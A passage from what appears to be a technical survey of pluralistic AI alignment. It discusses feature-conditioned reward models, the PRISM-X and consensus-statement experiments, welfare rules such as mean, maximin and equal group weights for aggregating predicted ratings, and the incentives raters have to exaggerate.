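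The pooled model in this analysis mostly describes the form of a response, so it can't represent a difference between religious and non-religious raters about what an answer on prayer should say. A language model that reads the whole text might use demographics better. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence about preferences for style than about preferences for substance.

### What returning raters chose

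In PRISM-X, run two years after PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked 530 of the original raters to compare four AI systems without knowing which was which. Each rater chose among the opening responses, talked to all four systems, and then rated and ranked them.

| System | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with an embedding for each rater | 31.8% | +5.78 points |
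| Trained on pooled PRISM preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 points |
| Original model | 22.0% | — |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 points |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The individual embeddings added another 1.46 points on a 100-point scale, a small but statistically significant gain. Their advantage in first choices was not quite significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the two trained systems did not differ significantly in the final rankings.

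The pooled system may already have been partly personalised. Kirk and colleagues point out that it could learn which answers suit the people who raise particular topics. If the raters returned with the same interests, its answers would have suited them even without information about who they were.

The systems with personal information in the prompt received either the rater's demographics or a longer profile that also summarised their preferences. These systems performed poorly, but they also gave the shortest answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, the disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, so the poor results may not be evidence against using such descriptions. The experiment also didn't test a reward model trained with demographic inputs.

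Raters found methods that infer preferences from demographics and other indirect evidence much less acceptable than methods that use stated preferences or judgements of responses. The average acceptability ratings were 52.5 and 74.2, respectively, on a 100-point scale.

PRISM-X also gives a rough idea of how consistent raters are. In 68.8% of cases, the system a person rated highest also came first in that person's ranking. Both answers came from the same session, so comparing them shows how much a person's answers depend on the form of the question, but not whether their preferences last.

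### Why the results conflict

Other researchers have found clearer benefits. Demographics reduced the average error in toxicity ratings by about 10% in both the jury learning experiment and the tests by Fleisig and colleagues, and DEM-MoE also did well on several datasets. The table shows how much the conditions differ:

| Evidence | Judgement | Raters in the test | Ratings per rater | Effect of demographics |
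|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | Toxicity | Familiar | About 31 | Error falls by 10% |
| Orlikowski and colleagues | Five kinds of rating | Familiar | About 41–350 | Small gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues | Five kinds of rating | New | About 41–350 | Almost no gain |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Survey opinions | New | About 70 | Clear gain |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Hate speech | New | About 43 | Minimal gain |
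| Chen and colleagues | Choice between AI responses | New | About 21 | Accuracy falls by 0.55 points |

The results conflict partly because the metrics differ. Demographics can reduce the error in predicted toxicity ratings by predicting who generally gives high or low ratings, but that tendency cancels out when a rater compares two responses. Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference in PRISM, where their personal weights reduced the squared error of predicted ratings without improving the predicted order of responses.

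How much rater features help depends on the task, because some features are closely related to the judgement being predicted. Political affiliation, for example, helps to predict political opinions. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier studies found the strongest effects when the text concerned the rater's own identity, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. There is less reason to expect age or education to predict whether someone prefers responses with bulleted lists.

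**The amount of data per person** affects whether a model can learn individual tastes. Identifiers written as text made predictions worse in the tests by Fleisig and colleagues, but Orlikowski and colleagues' model learned well from identifiers in the same format. Their model was much larger and had at most 1,481 raters to learn in any one task, compared with more than 17,000 in the full toxicity dataset.

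Recognising individual raters can't explain every favourable result. Fleisig and colleagues chose three questions that worked as well as full demographics, even though most combinations of answers probably didn't identify anyone. This suggests that the toxicity data contain a small but real difference between groups. Sorensen and colleagues used only 864 raters from the same source, so a small difference would be harder to detect.

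For general preferences between chatbot answers, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect demographics to improve accuracy much. But large gains on a few prompts may barely change overall accuracy. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger and older raters, and on 2% of prompts, 80% of the younger raters but only 40% of the older ones prefer the first answer. If the two groups have identical preferences on the rest, knowing raters' ages would raise accuracy by 10 points on those prompts but by only 0.2 points overall. A developer should choose the topics where groups are likely to disagree before running the test, and report results for those topics separately.

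### When only group averages are needed

A collective rating doesn't require ψ to predict every individual correctly. In the example of the two age groups, age explains only a sixth of the variation between raters but is enough to predict both groups' averages exactly.

The simulated raters in PRISM-X show that average preferences can be much easier to predict than individual ones. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a commercial language model, the real raters' profiles and conversations and asked it to rank the four systems. It identified a person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the overall strengths of the systems calculated from its rankings correlated at 0.99 with those calculated from human rankings, although it put the two best systems in the wrong order. These strengths were averages over all raters, so they don't show whether GPT-4o could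 predict differences between groups.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested differences between groups directly. Two small open language models answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. The models were not trained on the survey answers. When one of them, Qwen, was given only each respondent's age and gender, its country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (median −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52, and longer profiles did not consistently improve it.

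Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.028 in the main tests. It rose to 0.079 on a set of 22 questions when the prompt labelled the ends of the answer scale in words. A simple regression on five demographic facts, fitted to the real answers, reached 0.210. The demographics therefore contained some information about individuals that the language models didn't use.

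Qwen's country averages were not very good either. On average, its answers were too high in all 30 countries. Predicting each country's average from the real averages of neighbouring countries, without a language model, gave a correlation of 0.55 and less than a third of Qwen's typical error. Qwen also ranked countries backwards on many questions where a higher number meant less of the quality being measured. Wang found that the same labels largely corrected this.

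The countries whose average answers Qwen reproduced well weren't generally the ones where it predicted individuals well. When Wang ranked the countries on each measure, more than half of all pairs of countries changed order between the two rankings. A developer who needs group averages should therefore test directly how well the model predicts them.

Demographic groups may not be the best groups to average. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters by which of a few value profiles best fitted their past ratings. Two such groups kept 51% of the usable information in past ratings on OpinionQA and 60% on a dataset about chatbot safety. They predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. However, no census counts how many stakeholders belong to each of these value groups.

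The value of group predictions also depends on how much the makeup of the raters differs from that of the stakeholders. If older people are half of the raters but three quarters of the stakeholders, a 40-point gap between age groups makes the pooled share wrong by 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. With a 4-point gap, the error is 1 point, and the developer would gain little from a feature-conditioned model under the utilitarian mean. Rules that give priority to the worst-off group need separate predictions even when the raters match the stakeholders.

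To test group averages, the developer compares each predicted share with the share among held-out members of the group, allowing for chance. If 25 members judge each pair and 60% of the whole group prefers A, the observed share will typically differ from 60% by √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or about 10 points. If ψ's predictions typically differ from the observed shares by 12 points, the error due to ψ itself is about √(0.12² − 0.098²), or 7 points. The developer should calculate the same figure for the pooled model, and use the group features only if they reduce this error.

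## Combining predicted ratings into one reward

If ψ predicts group averages well enough, the developer can turn its predictions into a reward for training the AI system. This step takes little code, but it determines whose preferences the system will follow.

### From a description of the public to a reward

Conitzer and colleagues propose that the developer draw a set of rater feature vectors that matches the stakeholder population. The developer then predicts a rating of each response for every vector and uses a function W to combine each response's predicted ratings into its reward, ϱ.

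With two age groups, the developer needs only two predictions per response and can weight them by each group's share of the public. With many features, the developer has to draw a sample of feature vectors from the public. If predicted ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points across the public, 400 vectors give their mean to within about 0.2 points. Using the same sample for every response to a prompt helps, because a slight excess of older people then affects the rewards of all the responses.

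Scoring every response 400 times during training takes a lot of compute. A developer could instead calculate ϱ for a large set of responses and train an ordinary reward model to predict it, although this adds another source of error.

Drawing realistic vectors is hard because many countries publish the share of people in each age band and at each level of education, but not the share in each combination. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply the separate shares. Suppose 25% of the public is over 65 and 40% has a degree. Multiplying gives an estimate that 10% of the public are graduates over 65, but if only 20% of people over 65 have a degree, the true figure is 5%. Wu and colleagues then use a language model to remove implausible combinations, but warn that it may remove real minorities. Anonymised census records of individuals, where available, avoid both problems.

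### Reweighting the two age groups

In the example of the two age groups, 80% of younger raters and 40% of older ones prefer response A, or 60% overall. Now suppose younger people make up half of the raters but only 20% of the public. Support for A becomes

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%,

and the mean score gap becomes

0.2 × 1.39 + 0.8 × (−0.41) = −0.05.

The reward now slightly favours B. In the idealised training described earlier, with β = 5, the AI system would give A about 44% of the time instead of 88%.

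Averaging scores can produce a different winner from counting how many people prefer each response. If younger people are 24% of the public, only 49.6% of the public prefers A, but A's mean score is still 0.02 higher than B's, so A gets the higher reward. The younger group has more influence on the mean because its members agree more. A developer who wants to count people can average the predicted probabilities instead of the scores. With more than two responses, averaging each response's chance of beating its rivals gives a Borda score for the reweighted public.

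### How errors in ψ reach the reward

Under the utilitarian mean, the error in the collective rating is the weighted sum of the errors for each group:

error in ϱ = w_1·e_1 + … + w_G·e_G,

where w_g is group g's weight and e_g is the error in its predicted rating. Unrelated errors partly cancel. If ψ overrates long answers for every group, nothing cancels.

Reweighting can also expose errors that cancelled out in the original average. Suppose ψ exaggerates the difference between the age groups, predicting 90% support among younger people and 30% among older people instead of 80% and 40%. With equal groups, the predicted overall support is still 60%, so checking only the overall average would not reveal the error. When younger people are 20% of the public, the prediction is 42% instead of 48%.

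Giving more weight to a group with few raters also makes the overall estimate less certain. If older people make up 100 of 1,000 raters but 40% of the public, the weighted estimate of overall support is about as precise as one from 500 raters who match the public.

Maximin is more sensitive to prediction errors because it uses only the lowest prediction. Suppose ten groups would all rate a response 6, and ψ's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 4.5 on average. If the groups would all rate a second response 5, and ψ's errors for it have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, its lowest prediction will be about 4.7 on average. Maximin would then tend to choose the worse response because ψ predicts its ratings more accurately.

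A group's average rating can hide very low ratings within the group. If half of a group would rate a response 9 and the other half 1, ψ predicts 5, and maximin treats the group as moderately satisfied. This matters for any W that gives priority to low ratings, but not for the mean. Wu and colleagues found a related problem when they used language models to estimate how countries answer survey questions. On the subset of their data that they could check against individual survey records, generating several perspectives for each group instead of one reduced the country-level error by a third.

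For groups with no raters, ψ extrapolates from other people. The developer can calculate how much a missing group could change the result. If the group is 15% of the public and 55% of everyone else prefers A, overall support is between 47% and 62%, so the data don't show which response has a majority. Some stakeholders, such as small children and non-human animals, can't give ratings, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that they might need dedicated people to represent them.

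Training makes these errors worse, because reinforcement learning searches for responses with a high ϱ and will find some that score well only because ψ is wrong about them. The developer should therefore collect new human ratings of the trained system's responses, especially from the groups with the most weight per rater.

### Picking a winner instead of computing a reward

Conitzer and colleagues also describe two ways to use ψ without reinforcement learning. Both simulate a vote among the stakeholders.

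In the first, the vote takes place during training. The developer generates several responses to each prompt, predicts every sampled stakeholder's rating of each one, and applies a rule that picks a winner. The AI then learns to imitate the winning responses. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, but training doesn't distinguish a response that wins narrowly from one that nearly everybody prefers. The rule can also pick several winners. Conitzer and colleagues suggest merging three of them into one answer that presents them as typical views.

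In the second, the vote takes place each time someone uses the system. The language model writes k responses, ψ predicts how N stakeholders would rate each one, and the user sees the winner. With k = 16 and N = 100, this requires 1,600 predictions before every answer. But the developer can change the rule or the population without retraining anything, and can choose stakeholders who suit the question, such as patients for a question about hospital visits.

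The list of candidates can affect the result of a vote. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so a simulated vote that counts only first choices could easily split support in the same way. Choosing the response with the highest average rating avoids this problem, because adding a paraphrase doesn't change the ratings of the other responses.

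### An early test with written opinions

Researchers at DeepMind built a system of the second kind before Conitzer and colleagues wrote their proposal. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model meant to write statements that people with different political views could accept. More than 3,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in small groups, answering questions such as whether to lower speed limits.

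Each participant first wrote a short opinion. A version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, was given the question and the opinions and generated 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how much each participant would agree with each candidate, based on the question, the candidate and that participant's opinion. The written opinion thus served as the rater features f_i. An isoelastic welfare function combined the predictions, and the participants rated the winning statement on a seven-point scale.

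Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate every statement twice and removed about a third of them for inconsistency. They converted the remaining ratings into pairs, dropped pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less, and trained the reward model on 10,434 comparisons. This conversion discards information about how strong each preference was, because differences of two points and six points each become one comparison.

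They then assumed, for simplicity, that the predicted scores were cardinal and comparable between participants. Training on comparisons did not ensure this, because adding a constant to all of one participant's scores leaves that participant's predicted comparisons unchanged. The constant can, however, change which option wins under maximin or the Nash product.

The main version used the mean. In an experiment with 224 participants, groups gave its statements higher average agreement than those of an untuned Chinchilla about 80% of the time, excluding ties. Participants also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, or 59.5% on unfamiliar topics. These opinions were easier to beat because participants had written them to express their own views rather than to find agreement.

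The results on questions that had divided a group show more clearly what the ranking step added:

| System | Statements that divided the group less than the original proposal | Questions on which a statement won everyone's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with ranking by predicted welfare | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, without ranking | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Untuned, with examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 31.6% |
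| Untuned, without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

The second system used the same language model as the first but showed participants a statement without ranking the candidates. Ranking therefore increased the share of unanimous results by about 9 percentage points.

To test whether the statements reflected the group's opinions or were just well written and broadly appealing, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out one or two of the five opinions when generating some statements. Participants whose opinions they left out agreed less with the result, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality only 0.10 points lower, and that interval included zero. The statements therefore depended on the particular opinions in the group, but the test doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution, because the language model hadn't seen the missing opinions when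 it wrote the statements.

Bakker and colleagues also compared statements chosen by the mean, the Nash product and maximin. Each rule should have done best by its own standard, but none did. In the only comparison whose interval excluded chance, statements chosen by the mean had higher minimum agreement than statements chosen by maximin, the opposite of the expected result.

They suggest that the mean already helped the most dissatisfied members, so the rules tended to favour similar statements. The arbitrary constants in the scores could also have made maximin misidentify who was most dissatisfied. Or the 16 statements, all written by one model to find agreement, may have differed too little for the rule to matter. The choice of W may still matter, but a developer can't assume that training with maximin will help the worst-off group, and has to check that group's actual ratings.

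Some later researchers developed tools for group decisions, such as two that Halpern and colleagues mention, an AI mediator called the Habermas machine and a line of research called generative social choice. Others used the same idea to train AI systems for general use. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) learn a reward function for each person from comparisons, combine the functions with a family of welfare rules, and derive how much data this requires.

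### Equal people, equal groups or the worst-off group

A developer who averages ratings still has to choose the weights. Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the public, and ψ predicts these ratings on a common scale:

| Response | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (10%) | Mean, equal people | Mean, equal groups | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 4 | 3 | **6.9** | 5.3 | 3 |
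| Q | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | **6.0** | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5** |

P wins if every person counts equally, Q wins if every group does, and R wins under maximin.

**Equal weight for people** is the natural starting point for a system that serves a whole public. It follows the democratic principle that a voter's identity shouldn't matter, and if the ratings are combined by taking the mean, the result doesn't depend on how the developer divides people into groups. The main objection is that a small group can lose on almost every question where it disagrees with the majority. Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether the principle always applies to AI development, since some raters have more experience than others. Giving experts extra weight is easier to defend when judging whether an answer is accurate than when judging whether people like its tone.

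**Equal weight for groups** protects smaller communities from being outvoted. In the example, it gives a person in Group 3 six times as much influence as a person in Group 1. The result also depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer splits Group 1 into two groups of 30% with the same ratings, the mean for P rises to 6.25 while the mean for Q stays at 6.0, so P wins even though nobody's preferences have changed.

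Wu and colleagues offer a different argument for weighting groups equally, based on accuracy. They estimated the distribution of survey answers in each country by combining predictions for demographic groups. Equal weights gave the lowest error on the full benchmark with all four language models they tested, though the improvement was at most 0.008, on errors of about 0.27 to 0.29. Predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger population weights, particularly in lower-resource countries, so using those weights gave more influence to poor predictions. This is a reason to improve the predictions for large groups, but it doesn't morally justify giving their members less say.

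**Priority for the worst-off group** is most appealing when a bad response does serious harm, for example when health advice is safe for most people but dangerous for a minority. The drawback is that a small gain for the worst-off group outweighs any loss to the other groups, as long as they remain better off than that group. Maximin also depends on how the developer divides raters into groups. If the developer merges Groups 2 and 3, their average ratings become 3.75 for P, 7 for Q and 5 for R. The lowest rating for Q is then 6, so Q replaces R as the winner, although Group 3 still rates Q at only 4.

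Group weights can't moderate this priority if it is strong enough. As the isoelastic family's parameter ε grows, the lowest rating eventually determines the result, whatever positive weights the groups have. Ding and colleagues prove the equivalent for deciding whose ratings to buy.

A developer can instead set a minimum acceptable rating and maximise the population mean among the responses that meet it. A minimum of 4 excludes P, and Q has the highest mean of the remaining responses, at 6.4. This method still considers badly served groups without ignoring everyone else, but the minimum has to mean the same thing to every group.

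A single collective reward may be the wrong goal when groups want incompatible things. Conitzer and colleagues consider building several AI systems instead, just as diners who can't agree might go to different restaurants. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that the systems might conflict with each other.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed a training method around the maximin rule. They begin with a proof that a pooled reward model must misrepresent some groups. If η is a group's share of the feedback, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and the group's own is at least

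δ·(1 − η) / (4D),

where δ measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from those of the other groups and D limits the size of the numbers that describe each response. For the same δ, the minimum distance is 1.8 times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the feedback as for one that supplies 50%. They illustrate this with film reviews, for which a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted brevity. A language model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

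Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward. Its practical meaning is narrower, because it measures the gap between the trained system and each group's ideal system. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no single system can be ideal for both. Training with maximin can't remove that gap and can only change how it is divided between the groups.

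This method doesn't require rater features. It sorts raters into clusters using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting each reward model to the raters assigned to it. Reinforcement learning then aims to raise the average reward of whichever cluster has the lowest.

This differs from using maximin as W in the proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, which scores every response separately. Suppose two groups rate response A at (9, 1), B at (1, 9) and C at (4, 4). If the developer applies maximin to each response, the scores are 1, 1 and 4, so C scores highest. If the developer applies it to the system's average results, giving A half the time and B half the time is better than always giving C, because each group then gets 5 on average instead of 4. Averaging across prompts similarly lets a group's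 gains on one topic offset its losses on another. Averages suit minor matters of taste, but scoring each response separately is safer for answers that could seriously hurt someone, because good answers on other occasions do little to make up for the harm.

*MPO* (2025) reports that this kind of training is unstable because it has to balance competing objectives, and that it takes a lot of compute because it involves training several reward models. The paper instead proposes mixing models after training, which takes less compute. A single feature-conditioned model would save some of the compute needed for several reward models, but it wouldn't remove the instability, because the worst-off group can change during training.

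### Raters who exaggerate

The choice of rule also affects whether raters have a reason to be honest. In the earlier example with honest ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the first rater could lower the mean by reporting 0, but the median would stay at 6.

The median protects against exaggeration only if raters want the collective rating of each response to be close to their own. Raters who want a particular response to win can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose two raters rate response A at 5 and 9, and response B at 3 and 7. A third rater honestly rates A at 8 and B at 9. The medians are 8 for A and 7 for B, so A wins. If the third rater reports 0 for A instead, A's median falls to 5 and B wins.

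Maximin is especially easy to manipulate. In the example with three groups, R wins if everyone is honest. If the members of Group 1 report 0 for Q and R, P has the highest minimum and wins, which is the result they want. Any group can block a response in the same way.

A feature-conditioned reward model weakens the effect of one dishonest person in a large group, because ψ learns from everyone in it. But a rater in a small group can have a great deal of influence. Under the mean, and if ψ learns each group's average, changing one rating by d points changes the collective rating by about

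d × (group's weight) / (number of raters in the group).

Suppose one group is 50% of the public and has 500 raters, while another is 10% of the public and has 5. A rater in the first group who exaggerates by three points moves the collective rating by 0.003, while one in the second group moves it by 0.06, which is 20 times as much. Reweighting therefore gives people a reason to claim membership of an under-represented group, or to register several times. Setting a minimum number of raters per group and limiting the weight of any one rater reduce this incentive, but they also represent small groups less fully.

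Park and colleagues try to give raters a reason to report their opinions honestly. Each rater divides 100% of their support among the possible answers. The researchers assume that raters care about how close the collective result is to their own opinion and how much taking part costs them. They then set the costs so that honest reporting is each rater's best strategy whatever the others do. A developer might deduct these costs from raters' pay. The guarantee depends on knowing how much money raters would give up for more influence over the result, which is hard to establish for people with strong political motives.

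### Representing disagreement without rater features

A developer without rater profiles can still represent disagreement among raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a small ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, three of five reward functions should score A higher.

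The ensemble can be small. The paper proves that it can reach an average calibration error of ε with a number of functions proportional to 1/ε, so halving the error requires at most about twice as many functions. It also proves that the ensemble can stay nearly calibrated when the developer leaves out functions with extreme preferences. Leaving them out makes the system safer, but it could remove a real minority's view if that view is extreme.

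Developers can train a separate version of the AI system on each reward function. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use the versions, such as showing users more than one answer, letting them pick the version that suits them, or choosing a version at random each time. In the example, choosing at random would favour A about 60% of the time. A system trained on a single reward would favour A far more often if it were strongly optimised for high scores.

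The ensemble can't replace rater features when the raters differ from the public. It reproduces the raters' 60% support, but we can't use it to work out that support would be 48% in a population with fewer young people. Its reward functions also need not correspond to real kinds of people. Say half the raters prefer A to B on one prompt, and half prefer C to D on another. One function could favour A and C while the other favours B and D, or one could favour A and D while the other favours B and C. Both ensembles match the shares exactly, so we can't tell from the shares which preferences are held by the same people.

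| Approach | Information about raters | Can it represent a different population? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ with a welfare function | Features | Yes, by changing the weights | Errors for groups with few raters |
| Clusters with maximin | Identifiers and several comparisons from each rater | Only if the developer learns how common each cluster is | One badly modelled cluster can control training |
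| Pairwise calibrated ensemble | None | No | Reward functions may not match real people |
| Nash learning from human feedback | None | No | A majority can still override a minority with more at stake |

A developer could also combine the first and third approaches by fitting a small calibrated ensemble within each demographic group and weighting the groups to match the public. This would preserve disagreement within each group and account for differences between the raters and the stakeholders. But it would need many raters in every group, because splitting a small group's data among several reward functions makes each one less reliable.
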